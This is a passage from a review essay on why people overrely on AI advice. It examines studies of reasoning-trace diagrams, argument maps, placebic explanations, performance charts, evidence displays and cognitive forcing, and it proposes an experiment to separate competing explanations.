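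Participants' descriptions suggest why. In the full-trace group, 35 percent described the chatbot as their main source of answers, while 21 percent worked out an answer first, then compared it with the model's reasoning. Some found the trace too long to read properly, and one asked the chatbot to "dumb it down".

### Drawing the reasoning as a diagram

If the length of reasoning traces is the problem, a diagram might solve it. *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) is a system that turns traces from DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, into interactive diagrams. A second language model divides each trace into phases, such as a first solution and later checks, and summarizes each phase. Users can open a phase to read the original text. Eighteen people worked with one trace as plain text and two others in different visual layouts.

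The layouts made the reasoning easier to read. When participants estimated how much of the trace the model had spent on checking, their median error was 14.6 percentage points with plain text and 0.3 points with either layout, partly because the display showed the share directly. Participants also summarized the model's strategy better with the layouts, and 17 of the 18 preferred a layout to the text.

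They were no better at judging whether the model's answer was right. The scores were 17 out of 18 with plain text, 17 with one layout and 16 with the other. The problems were easy (one was to add 48 and half of 48), which left almost no room for improvement, so a harder test might have found a benefit. Still, these results don't show that better comprehension would help users catch more errors.

*Graphionale*, by Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), did test this on harder problems. It draws a language model's reasons as an argument map, with boxes for premises and conclusions and coloured lines for support and objection. The 204 participants each answered 15 questions, first alone and then after seeing the model's reasons. For five of the questions, the reasons supported a wrong answer. About half of the participants saw a map, and the others saw the same reasons as text with headings and bullet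 points. Some worked on verbal puzzles, such as deducing the order of seven objects, and others on visual puzzles, finding the pattern in a grid of shapes.

| Change with a map instead of text | Verbal puzzles | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a wrong answer | 14 points lower | about 11 points higher* |
| Rejected a wrong answer and chose the right one | 13 points higher | 23 points lower |
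| Rejected a right answer | about 3 points higher* | 19 points higher |
| Satisfaction | lower | higher |

*Calculated from the published interaction effects; the paper does not report these two differences as significant.

The result for verbal puzzles is the best evidence so far that a picture of reasoning can reduce overreliance. The picture helped only on the hard questions, where acceptance of wrong answers fell by 20 points. Both groups had the same reasons available, so the improvement came from the format. But because everyone in the experiment had reasons available, it can't show whether people do better with a map than with only an answer.

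The map did harm on visual puzzles. Wang and colleagues suggest that it created a feeling of understanding that replaced checking, and people did spend less time with the map than with the text (28 seconds versus 37). But if the map had mainly made the reasons more convincing, people should also have accepted more of the right answers, and they rejected far more of them. It seems at least as likely that the map made it hard to connect the reasons to the shapes. Participants asked for colour-coding and for highlights on the puzzle itself.

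On both kinds of puzzle, people were less satisfied with the format that helped them more, so a designer who relied on users' preferences would have chosen the less helpful format each time.

### Whether the reasons have to be faithful

The success with verbal puzzles doesn't show that interpretability prevents overreliance, because the reasons didn't describe how a model had reached its answer. Wang and colleagues chose each answer in advance, right or wrong, and had GPT-5.4 write reasons to support it. Before the experiment, they examined 60 sets of reasons for wrong answers. Half contained a false conclusion from valid evidence, and 43 percent contained false or invented evidence. The reasons for right answers had almost none of these flaws. The wrong answers in the experiment therefore came with mistakes that a careful reader could find, but there may be fewer such mistakes when a model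 reaches a wrong answer through its own reasoning.

The other studies of language models don't include the missing test either. Felder and colleagues do not claim that a trace reflects the model's underlying processes. Fernandes and colleagues, citing Turpin and colleagues (2023) among others, conclude that a trace is made for users to read, and that designers should not present it as showing what happens inside the model.

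Reasons can help someone catch a mistake in two ways, only one of which depends on faithfulness. First, a reason can make a claim about the case that the user can check. If the screen gives "the glaze contains no sugar" as a reason for Meal 2, the cook can read the label and find that it is false, whether or not the model ever used that reason. The verbal puzzles worked this way, since participants could compare each box with the question, and so did the highlighted paths through large mazes. The visual puzzles did not, because a box of words was hard to compare with a grid of shapes.

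The second way is to reveal that the model relied on something irrelevant, such as the parsley on the plate. This works only if the explanation is faithful and the user recognises the problem and acts on it. The age-guessing experiment gives little reason to expect that users will, since maps that highlighted the wall did not significantly reduce people's trust. Fernandes and colleagues cite a more encouraging study by von Zahn and colleagues (2025), in which faithful explanations of a prediction model improved people's ability to judge their own performance, particularly when the explanations showed where human and AI reasoning differed. A cook who learned that the model had relied on the parsley could probably see that parsley has little to do with blood sugar, but she would find it much harder to judge a faithful explanation that pointed to the texture of the sauce.

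## Whether a chart persuades by being there

A reason on the screen can help the cook catch a mistake only if she reads it. She may instead see a chart, assume that a program with charts must be good, and serve Meal 2 without reading the chart. The chart would then lead to overreliance regardless of its complexity or the AI's record.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, make this argument about explanations, but it would apply equally to performance charts. In premises, it runs:

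1. Checking an explanation takes effort, which people tend to avoid.
2. Instead of checking each explanation, people form a general view of how competent the AI is.
3. The presence of an explanation improves that view, whatever the explanation contains.
4. People therefore follow the AI more often, including when it is wrong.

### Whether people check

The maze experiments showed that people check less when checking is laborious. Buçinca and colleagues' experiment suggests that people may not check even when it is fairly easy. Their 199 participants saw photographs of meals and had to choose a replacement for the ingredient that contained the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI suggested a replacement and listed the ingredients it had recognised. Whenever it was wrong, it had failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate, and participants could have noticed that this ingredient was missing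 by comparing the list with the photograph.

Few people seem to have done so. When the AI was wrong, participants who saw its suggestion and explanation right away picked the right ingredient to remove only 8 percent of the time and the AI's wrong one 64 percent of the time. People who answered the same questions without an AI were right 49 percent of the time. Participants who had to wait for the suggestion, ask for it or answer first got the same explanation, but they picked the AI's wrong ingredient less often, 48 percent of the time.

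This is good evidence for the first premise but provides little evidence about the third. Nobody in the experiment saw the AI's suggestion without an explanation, so the results can't show whether the explanation made people follow the suggestion more. Buçinca and colleagues cite earlier research for that part of the argument.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) did include such a comparison. Its law school experiment is the one Guo and colleagues reanalysed. The study's 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered law school admission questions. In each task the AI was about as accurate as people working alone. Some participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words or a short written argument.

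Participants' descriptions of how they used the AI support the first premise. Of those who had explanations, 42 percent mentioned using them, but only 5 percent mentioned using them to check the AI's reasoning. Another 9 percent used the highlights to skim the review faster. People don't always report everything they do, but these answers don't suggest much careful checking.

The second premise also has some support. One participant got several beer reviews wrong and then followed the AI's recommendation every time. Another stopped taking its advice on book reviews after two wrong answers. Both adopted a general policy towards the AI, but they based it on results, since the screen told them after each review whether they had been right. Others followed the AI only when its confidence was above some threshold, such as 85 percent. That is also a general rule, but its outcome still depends on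 the individual case.

The third premise is harder to support. For beer reviews and law school questions, an explanation of the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. This could happen because the mere presence of an explanation raised reliance, or because participants read the explanation and found it convincing. For book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by about 5 points when the AI was wrong.

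Results from another of Bansal and colleagues' displays count against the idea that an explanation persuades just by being there. The display highlighted evidence for both the AI's answer and the alternative. When the AI's confidence was low, people who saw both sets of highlights agreed with it less often than people who saw only the evidence for its answer. If people had responded only to the presence of an explanation, the second set of highlights should not have made them more sceptical.

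### Reasons without content

A better test is to give people an explanation that contains no information. The idea comes from an experiment in the 1970s by Langer and colleagues, in which a researcher asked people at a library copying machine to let her go first. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) summarises the results. When she had only five pages to copy, 60 percent agreed if she gave no reason and 94 percent if she said she was in a rush. If she said she had to make copies, which added no information to the request, 93 percent agreed.

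Eiband and colleagues tried the same thing with a mock-up of a nutrition app. Thirty people planned meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad, and the app recommended salad for lunch. Ten people saw no explanations. Ten saw empty ones, which the paper calls "placebic", for example that the app needed certain details because the algorithm required them. Ten saw real explanations, which described the calculations and gave the app's level of certainty.

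| Explanations | Chose the salad | Median agreement with "I trust the algorithm and its recommendations" (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 10 | 3 |
| Empty | 4 of 10 | 4 |
| Real | 4 of 10 | 5 |

The groups are tiny, so this supports the third premise less strongly than it seems to. If the empty explanations had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least as wide as 0 to 4 about 9 percent of the time. The explanations also weren't quite empty. In one, people read that the recommended meal would give the best result because the algorithm had calculated it. The reason is worthless, but the promise of the best result is a claim about the salad, and the group without explanations wasn't given that claim. The four people who chose the salad said they wanted the best possible result for the mother, so they may well have read the text and believed it.

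Choosing the salad wasn't clearly a mistake, since the mother was willing to eat it if avoiding it would affect her weight loss too much. Eiband and colleagues also chose a low-stakes task to match the five-page request. They leave open whether an empty explanation would work for a riskier decision, such as a medical one.

Ehsan and colleagues studied how people with and without a background in AI perceived different kinds of explanation, and found that both groups had unwarranted faith in numbers. This fits the idea that a display can seem intelligent to people who can't interpret it. But people can view an explanation favourably without accepting bad advice because of it.

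Other experiments suggest that a poor explanation can be worse than none. In Nourani, Kabir and colleagues' *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (2019), people working with an image classifier significantly underestimated its accuracy when its explanations made little sense to humans. In Spillner, Ringe and colleagues' *My, my, how can I resist you?*, people judged, with an AI's help, whether songs had been winners or losers in the Eurovision Song Contest. Those who saw what the paper calls bogus explanations, which sounded plausible but had little to do with how the AI worked, were less likely to follow the AI than those who saw no explanation.

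Even genuine explanations can make people less likely to trust a system or follow its recommendations. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) tested explanations of programs that choose actions based on explicit beliefs and goals. Full explanations reduced trust compared with no explanation, possibly because they were too long or complex. The paper also cites Kaptein and colleagues, whose participants were less likely to follow a recommendation that came with an explanation.

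The random heatmap in the age-guessing experiment is the closest thing to a picture with no information. The model was better than the participants at guessing ages, so their guesses should have improved if the heatmap had made them rely more on the model, but they did not.

### Cars, trust and responsibility

In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues tried to measure the steps between seeing an explanation and following bad advice. Their 200 participants judged whether each of twelve cars was worth more than $15,000. They gave an initial answer, saw an AI's advice and could then change their answer. About half also saw a SHAP chart of the features behind the advice. The researchers altered some of the data so that the AI was right only half the time, and participants never learned how well they or the AI had done.

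Afterwards, participants rated how transparent the AI seemed, how competent they thought it was and how responsible it was for the outcome. Matschak and colleagues then estimated how these ratings related to the number of right answers people had abandoned for wrong advice. At a given level of trust and responsibility, people who found the AI more transparent abandoned fewer right answers. But they also tended to trust its competence more and to hold it more responsible, and both ratings went with abandoning more right answers. The estimates add up to a small increase:

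$$\underbrace{-0.255}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{0.211}_{\text{through trust}} + \underbrace{0.217}_{\text{through responsibility}} = 0.173$$

The middle term resembles what the competence argument describes, since people who thought they could see how the AI worked considered it more competent and accepted more of its mistakes. However, only the chart was assigned at random, so people who had often switched to the AI's answer may have rated it as competent afterwards because they had switched. Transparency and trust were also so closely correlated (0.77) that their effects are hard to separate. The beneficial effect of transparency appears only after the model adjusts for the other two ratings.

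The effect of the chart itself is more informative, and it was weak. Seeing the chart had a correlation of 0.097 with trust in the AI's competence and 0.105 with the number of right answers abandoned. Neither is statistically significant, since with 200 people a correlation has to reach about 0.14. The second correlation corresponds to about 1.1 right answers abandoned per person with the chart and 0.85 without it. The chart may have increased overreliance slightly, but the experiment doesn't establish this, or that the chart made people think the AI more competent. There was also no group with an uninformative chart, so even a clear effect could have come from what the bars showed rather than from the chart's presence.

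### Graphs and brain scans

Research outside AI on whether people believe a claim more readily when it looks scientific might also support the third premise. The best-known study of charts is Tal and Wansink's *Blinded with science* (2014), which Tal describes in The Jury Expert's *looks like science must be true* (2015). In the first experiment, 61 people read that a new drug had reduced the occurrence of the common cold from 87 to 47 percent. Half of them also saw a bar chart of the same two numbers. Almost 97 percent of those who saw the chart believed the drug would reduce illness, compared with 68 percent of those who had only the text.

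A second experiment, with 56 students, had a similar result, and the effect was larger among students who said they believed in science. Tal and Wansink concluded that the chart was persuasive because people associate graphs with science. If that is right, a four-bar chart under an AI's advice could have the same effect.

Dragicevic and Jansen, in *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?*, suspected that the chart had simply helped people understand how well the drug worked. The original study tested understanding by asking students, about half an hour later, to recall the percentage by which the drug reduced illness, but people can remember a number without understanding it. Dragicevic and Jansen instead asked how many of 20 people who would otherwise catch a cold would still catch one if they took the drug. They repeated the two chart experiments in four studies with 623 people in total.

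None of Dragicevic and Jansen's four studies showed that the chart made the drug more convincing. In the first, 87 percent of people with the chart believed that the drug reduced illness, compared with 90 percent of people without it. The main difference from Tal and Wansink's original study was in the group without a chart, where 10 of the original 31 participants had doubted the drug. The chart may have improved understanding a little. Errors on the question about 20 people were 35 percent smaller with the chart in the first study, but the next two studies found smaller differences that could easily have been due to chance. The first three studies recruited people from many countries, so Dragicevic and Jansen ran the last one with US residents, as in the original.

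Brain images have a similar history. McCabe and Castel (2008) reported that people judged the scientific reasoning in an article more favourably when the article included a picture of a brain. Michael and colleagues tried to repeat the study online with 197 participants and found no sign of the effect, according to Lumen Learning's *The Replication Crisis*.

The evidence that irrelevant scientific language persuades people is somewhat better. Tal cites an experiment by Weisberg and colleagues (2008) in which irrelevant mentions of brain scans and frontal lobes made explanations of psychological findings more convincing, but only when the explanations were otherwise poor. However, a sentence about brain circuitry adds a claim that people may believe explains something, whereas the bars in the drug experiment added no claim to the text.

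These failed replications remove the best reason for assuming that a plain bar chart impresses people whatever it shows. The strongest remaining hint that it does is the finding, reported by Cao and colleagues, that people relied on an AI more even when the screen stated an accuracy of 50 percent. The replications don't disprove the competence argument, though, because believing a claim about a cold remedy is different from giving up one's own answer, and an AI's users may have different expectations from readers of a drug report.

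### An experiment to tell the explanations apart

A performance chart is a special case because it is about competence. A cook who reads that the AI has been right 16 times out of 20, compared with 13 for her, and decides that it is more competent has understood the chart. The competence argument is a separate explanation only if she would react the same way to a chart with no scores, or to one that showed the AI losing. In the meal study the AI usually did better than the participants, so the chart would be expected to increase reliance under either account.

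Three explanations could account for such an increase. People may be overloaded and miss details of the case, they may take the presence of a chart as a sign that the AI is competent, or they may sensibly infer from the scores that the AI is more likely to be right. Each explanation predicts something different about charts that Chen and colleagues did not test.

In a suitable experiment, participants would first choose one meal from each of 20 pairs on their own, which would give each of them a real score. For each of 20 new pairs, they would then choose a meal, see the AI's recommendation and a display, and choose again. Everyone would get the same advice on the new pairs. The researchers could prepare several models that give the same recommendations on the new pairs but did better or worse on the first 20, so that they could show honest records both above and below a participant's score.

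One group would see only the recommendation. The table shows how often each explanation predicts the other groups would switch to the AI's answer, compared with the recommendation-only group. The scores are examples.

| Display | Overload | Sign of competence | Sensible inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four bars for how often the AI and the user chose the left or right meal | Little change | More often | No change |
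| Four bars, AI ahead by 16 to 13 | Little change | More often | More often |
| Four bars, AI behind by 10 to 13 | Little change | More often | Less often |
| AI ahead by 16 to 13, split by four plate colours into 16 bars | More often, mainly for wrong advice | More often | As often as with four bars, given time to add them up |

The chart of left and right choices looks like a performance chart but contains no information about accuracy. If it raised reliance as much as the chart on which the AI was ahead, that would be strong evidence for the competence argument, because four bars are unlikely to overload anyone. The chart on which the AI was behind is the best test of sensible inference, since whoever has the better overall score is also right in most disagreements. If participants followed an AI that was behind more often than they followed one with no chart, the scores could not be the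 reason.

The chart split by plate colour tests for overload. It adds bars but no useful information, provided the AI's lead is about the same for every colour. A crowded chart might also look more impressive, so the researchers should also vary the viewing time, giving some participants ten seconds with the display and others as long as they like. If overload is the cause, the crowded chart should do the most harm under the time limit and much less without it.

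Every group should get the same introduction to the AI. FCAI's *Just believing that an AI is helping boosts your performance* describes research in which people's expectations of an AI affected their results, and Welsch, one of the researchers, argues that such studies need placebo controls. Eiband and colleagues similarly recommend comparing real explanations with both empty ones and none. At the end of the study, researchers should ask participants whether they or the AI had the better record. Participants who more often followed an AI with a worse record than their own, and couldn't say that its record was worse, probably never read the chart.

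By the same calculation as for the meal study, each combination of display and time limit would need about 245 people to detect a 10-point rise in the share of right answers that people abandon for wrong advice. To show that the uninformative chart works as well as a real one, the researchers would have to decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, then collect enough data to rule out a difference of that size. A non-significant result would not be enough, because a small study could easily miss a difference that exists.

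Both the presence of a chart and the scores it shows could increase switching. For example, if switching rose by 4 points with an uninformative chart and by 15 points with a chart showing the AI ahead, the presence of a chart would account for about 4 points and the scores for the other 11.

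## Displays that help users catch errors

An overall score of 16 out of 20 can help the cook judge how much to trust the AI in general, but it can't help her pick out a bad recommendation, because the score is the same whether the AI is right or wrong about the glazed chicken. To catch an error, she needs information specific to the meal, such as the AI's score for that kind of meal or a fact she can check against a label. She also has to look at that information, and whether she does may depend on when the AI's advice appears.

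### Scores by type of case

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested the effect of giving people descriptions of how well an AI did on particular groups of cases, in tasks that involved fake reviews, satellite images and birds. Across 225 participants, these descriptions could make people more accurate, both because people spotted more of the AI's failures and because they relied on it more where it was accurate. The descriptions presented the AI's performance in words and did not explain how it reached its answers. The study is the clearest counterexample to the idea that only interpretability can protect users from an AI's mistakes.

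The cook in the invented example benefited in the same way from knowing that the AI did badly on mixed dishes. Fok and Weld give a more familiar example, a camera's automatic exposure, which usually works but can go wrong in snow. Experienced photographers override it when they see a snowy landscape, without needing to inspect the camera's software.

A designer can also split the AI's performance record by what the AI recommends. If a disease-screening AI rarely raises false alarms but sometimes misses the disease, a user can accept its alarms and spend their time checking the patients it cleared.

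The hard part is finding the AI's weak spots. In the cook's chart, the AI was right about 4 of 8 covered meals. If it were really right 80 percent of the time on every type of food, it would get 4 or fewer of 8 meals right about 6 percent of the time for a type chosen in advance. But if a designer searched through ten types with eight past meals each, at least one type would look that bad about 44 percent of the time. The cook would then start to reject good advice because of a weakness that doesn't exist. With 40 past meals of each type, the AI would almost never score 50 percent or lower on any of them by chance.

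Showing users a real weak spot in the AI helps only if they can recognise it and do better there than the AI. The cook can see that a sauce covers the chicken, but she might not be able to tell that a photograph resembles the ones on which the AI does badly. A beginner who can only guess about covered food gains nothing by overruling an AI that is also guessing. This kind of display should therefore help people most where they know something the AI doesn't.

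### Facts the user can check

Fok and Weld mainly argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the AI's advice. They support this with a table of 29 comparisons from earlier studies. In the five where they judged that the explanation allowed verification, people with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three it was also true when people saw only the AI's advice and its confidence, so the explanations may have added nothing.

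The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the studies themselves after the results were known. They also set a demanding standard by comparing people who had explanations with the AI alone. If an AI is much better than people at a task, an explanation might help them catch several of its mistakes and they could still perform worse than the AI alone.

They give two reasons why an explanation of the AI's reasoning seldom exposes a mistake. The AI may be wrong for a credible reason, such as the lentils in Meal 2, or right for a bad one. If the screen showed that the AI had chosen Meal 2 for its parsley, the cook might reject the better meal. At best she would ignore the AI and work out the answer herself, which saves no time.

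A display also has to help users verify the answer to the specific question. Fok and Weld imagine a maze with three exits, where the task is to find the nearest. A highlighted path to one exit proves that someone can reach it, but not that the others are farther away. They predict that people would do better if shown the shortest path to each exit. The dinner choice also requires a comparison. A label showing that the glaze contains sugar counts against Meal 2, but the cook still has to weigh that sugar against the bread roll and the potato. A useful display would list the carbohydrate in each meal.

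What users gain from perfect verification depends on how good they are without the AI. Suppose an AI is right with probability $a$, and a person working alone is right with probability $h$, whether or not the AI is. If that person can always tell whether the AI is right, and otherwise solves the problem alone, the expected accuracy is

$$a + (1-a)\,h.$$

In Fok and Weld's example, people sort images into 1,000 categories with help from an AI that is right only 10 percent of the time. Someone who is 80 percent accurate alone reaches 82 percent, and someone who is 50 percent accurate alone reaches 55 percent. The less accurate person gains more from the AI's right answers, but the more accurate person is much more likely to find the right answer when the AI is wrong. When there are only two meals to choose from, this difference disappears, because rejecting the wrong meal leaves the right one.

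### Showing people the evidence

A fact-checking system can show the documents it based its verdict on. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 non-experts a language model's verdicts on eight claims, such as that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Each came with the model's certainty as a percentage and two documents that people could click to open. People then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

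Everyone could open the documents, but the written explanations differed by group:

| Explanation | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for the verdict | 76% | 39% |
| Reasons for the model's uncertainty | 71% | 32% |
| None, only the verdict and certainty restated | 73% | 36% |

In all three groups, people used right verdicts about twice as often as wrong ones. That is much better than in the meal study, where people switched to the AI's answer about equally often whether it was right or wrong. The type of explanation made no significant difference. But even if every decision were independent, the gap between 39 and 36 percent would have a margin of error of about 8 points, so giving reasons for the verdict could still have increased overreliance by a fair amount.

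Warren and colleagues suggest that people could judge the verdicts because they had access to the evidence. This is plausible, because people did read it. Only three of the 208 people never opened a document, and 64 percent opened both documents for every claim. In earlier experiments that offered links to outside pages, only about 10 to 28 percent clicked on them. However, every group had the documents, so the experiment can't show that they reduced overreliance. The claims may simply have been easier to judge than pairs of meals.

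The study also made wrong verdicts easier to avoid, because people could choose to do more research without having to do any or commit to another answer. A cook who wants more research has to do it while the relative waits for dinner. The whole session, including the questionnaires, took about half an hour on average, so people probably spent a few minutes at most reading the evidence for each claim, which is still a long time for a routine choice.

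The pilot sessions suggest another limit. People were reading the documents and ignoring the AI, so the researchers reworded the task and added a time limit to draw attention back to the AI. If the evidence is short and clear enough, people may be finding their own answer instead of checking the AI's. This prevents overreliance, but it also removes much of the reason for having the AI.

Warren and colleagues describe an experiment in which Kim and colleagues (2025) varied whether a language model's answers listed sources. Participants overrelied on the answers less when sources were listed. They opened any of the sources only 22 to 28 percent of the time, so the names of the sources may have helped more than their contents did. The researchers had selected sources with correct information, but a real chatbot can cite a bad source or quote a good one out of context.

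People can also misjudge the evidence itself. Warren and colleagues hid where the documents came from, and some participants treated statistics as a sign of a reliable source. One participant usually sided with the AI if the evidence had "actual numbers and data from respectable sources", although the screen did not identify the sources. A document full of statistics might therefore persuade users for much the same reason that charts may.

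### Seeing what the AI left out

A user can check an AI's documents to see whether it misread something, but the mistake may instead come from a document it never retrieved. *VizCopilot* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem by adding a map of a company's files and messages to an office chatbot. Each item is a dot, grouped with others on the same topic, and the dots the chatbot used for its answer light up. If someone asks about marketing and a marketing topic stays dark, the answer has probably missed something. The chart in the cancer study had no equivalent feature, so doctors had to notice for themselves that the model had ignored the chemotherapy.

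Fourteen people who already used Microsoft 365 Copilot tried the display with invented records from a company of 1,000 employees. One task was to identify an employee. The chatbot mixed up employees who had the same name, and 10 of the 14 noticed when they looked at the files. Participants could also drag a group of items into the chat to correct what the chatbot used, and they said they needed fewer prompts to get the answer they wanted.

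The study shows that people can use such a map to find errors, but not how much it helps. Everyone used an ordinary chatbot first and the map second, and Lee and colleagues did not measure how often people accepted right or wrong answers. Participants also tended not to check answers to questions that seemed simple, some of which were harder than they looked. The designers admit that the display is overwhelming at first. Their participants already knew the ordinary chatbot well, but a newcomer would have to learn both.

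### When the form of a display hides the evidence

People can check an answer only against evidence they can read. In *Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?*, Liu, Suma Rosenberg and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of showing the same kind of information. The 32 participants stood in a two-floor building and had 20 seconds to decide which of four coffee machines would get them a coffee soonest, given the walking distance and a wait of 15 seconds for each person in the queue.

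All participants wore an augmented-reality headset, which adds computer images to the wearer's view of the room. In some trials it showed a flat map of each floor, and in others an "X-ray" view through the walls, with the machines in their real positions and life-sized figures in the queues. In half of the trials, an AI also suggested a machine. Of every eight suggestions, five were the best choice, two were second-rate and one was the worst.

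| | Flat map | X-ray view |
|---|---|---|
| Median score without the AI (0 to 1) | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| Median score with the AI | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| Flawed suggestions accepted, per eight trials | 0.72 | 1.41 |
| Suggestions rejected for a worse choice, per eight trials | 0.84 | 1.63 |
| Average time with the AI | 12.1 seconds | 13.0 seconds |

Participants accepted about twice as many flawed suggestions with the X-ray view, which Liu and colleagues had expected to help because people would not have to translate a map into the space around them. Liu and colleagues describe the problem as mainly overreliance, because participants accepted more flawed suggestions than they would have by choosing at random. But participants also replaced suggestions with something worse about twice as often. It seems more accurate to say that the X-ray view made it harder to tell good suggestions from bad ones.

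The interviews support this. Some participants couldn't count the people in a queue because the figures overlapped. Others thought a machine was close because they could see it through a wall, even though the walk to it was long. With the map, 22 of the 32 said they usually chose a machine before looking at the AI's suggestion, whereas people using the X-ray view more often started from the suggestion. People were no less confident in their choices with the X-ray view, so they may not have realised how much worse they were doing.

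This is better evidence that visual form matters than the comparisons of percentages and traffic lights, although the X-ray view was also new to people, and some found the AI's suggestions more convincing in that view because they looked real. The map made the facts of the case easy to read. It had no explanation either, so the X-ray view's lack of one was not the problem. People using the X-ray view were better at pointing to the machine they had chosen, so it might help people find their way after making a decision.

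### Making people think first

If people don't check the AI's suggestions, a designer can change the procedure instead of the display. Cognitive forcing means interrupting a quick decision so that the person has to think about it, as a checklist does in a hospital. In their meal experiment, Buçinca and colleagues did this by making people answer before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it.

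The table shows the share of questions on which people picked the right ingredient to remove. The figures for when the AI's advice was right are calculated from the other two rows, using the fact that the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions.

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's advice was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI's advice was right | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |
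| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Cognitive forcing more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, but people still did far worse on those questions than people without an AI. It also seems to have slightly lowered accuracy when the AI was right. Since the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, this small loss cancelled out nearly all of the gain. Cognitive forcing could still be worthwhile where following bad advice is dangerous and ignoring good advice is merely inconvenient.

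The benefit was also smaller on the full task of picking the right ingredient to remove and the best replacement for it. When the AI was wrong, people got both right 9 percent of the time with cognitive forcing and 3 percent without it. With cognitive forcing, they followed the AI's wrong suggestion in full slightly less often (26 percent against 30), but this difference was not significant.

People rated the forcing designs as more complex. When the advice was wrong, they generally did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. Buçinca and colleagues did not report decision times, but the version with a delay adds 30 seconds to every question. A cook who has to wait that long for each recommendation may well stop using the app.

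Buçinca and colleagues also compared people who enjoy effortful thinking with people who enjoy it less. They conclude that the first group benefited more. This would be worrying, since that group already did better at the task, but the evidence is mixed. When the AI was wrong, the share of right ingredients rose by nearly the same amount in both groups (21 points in the first and 17 in the second). Only the first group improved significantly on the full task, but a significant result in one group and not in the other doesn't show that the two groups differ. The comparison was also based on motivation, so it doesn't show whether experts or beginners benefit more.

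Answering first is not enough by itself. Everyone in the meal study by Chen and colleagues did so, and they still gave up 46 percent of their right answers when the AI contradicted them. In the apartment experiments, however, answering first seemed to remove the harm done by showing people the model. One difference may be that an unusual apartment gives people a good reason to doubt the model's price, while the cook's first answer may be little more than a hunch. Making people answer first will help only if they have some basis for their answer.

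Buçinca and colleagues suggest using such interruptions only where they are likely to improve the decision. A performance record split by type of case could help a designer choose where to use them. The app could give its advice at once for food in plain view, and ask the cook for her own answer first when a sauce or glaze covers the food. This would keep most of the convenience, but it would depend on the app really being less accurate with covered food.

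### Displays for people who do not look

All of these displays require some effort from the user, and Marai and colleagues doubt that people who already trust an AI will make that effort. They argue that research on visualising AI models has mostly served people who build models or adopt them early, and who want to explore how a model works. Many of the doctors who later use the model don't share that interest, which Marai and colleagues compare to their own lack of interest in how a spam filter works.

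Even a faithful explanation can't prevent overreliance if users don't look at it. For example, the gallery of similar patients in the digital twin for cancer treatment was a favourite of the people who helped build the system, but wider audiences neither used it nor saw its value.

Marai and colleagues base this on their own projects and do not count how many doctors trusted a wrong prediction or ignored the gallery. Their account of how experts come to rely on software is believable, but it doesn't establish how common the problem is. Some of the trust they describe may be justified. The clinicians on one team pointed out that their tools had performed well in tests at several international centres. In another case, the lead author's own group used a program for finding cells in images without checking how well it had been validated, because it did what they needed.

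The proposed displays are meant to work without any clicking. They could include a gallery of the AI's past failures, compare its results on training data with its results on new data, or show how its accuracy has changed since doctors began to use it. The digital twin already has two such features. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down icon shows how much data the model had to support its recommendation. A second prediction, based on the most similar past patients, appears beside the main one to make doctors pause. The designers also considered written warnings, which they compare to the ineffective disclaimers on AI search summaries. They considered larger markers too, but these covered up the prediction.

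Marai and colleagues present these ideas as research questions and report no test of whether any of them helps doctors catch errors. The icon is promising because it can change from patient to patient, but the AI can be right even when it has little data. A failure gallery could show the cook that the AI has trouble with glazed dishes. However, six failures out of eight glazed dishes would look the same as six out of 600, so the gallery should also show how many the AI got right.

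Showing a second prediction from a simpler method has a similar problem. When the two predictions differ, the doctor has a reason to look more closely, but the simpler method may be the one that is wrong. If it is wrong more often than the main model, some doctors will reject good advice because of it. A test would therefore have to count the correct predictions that doctors reject as well as the wrong ones they catch.
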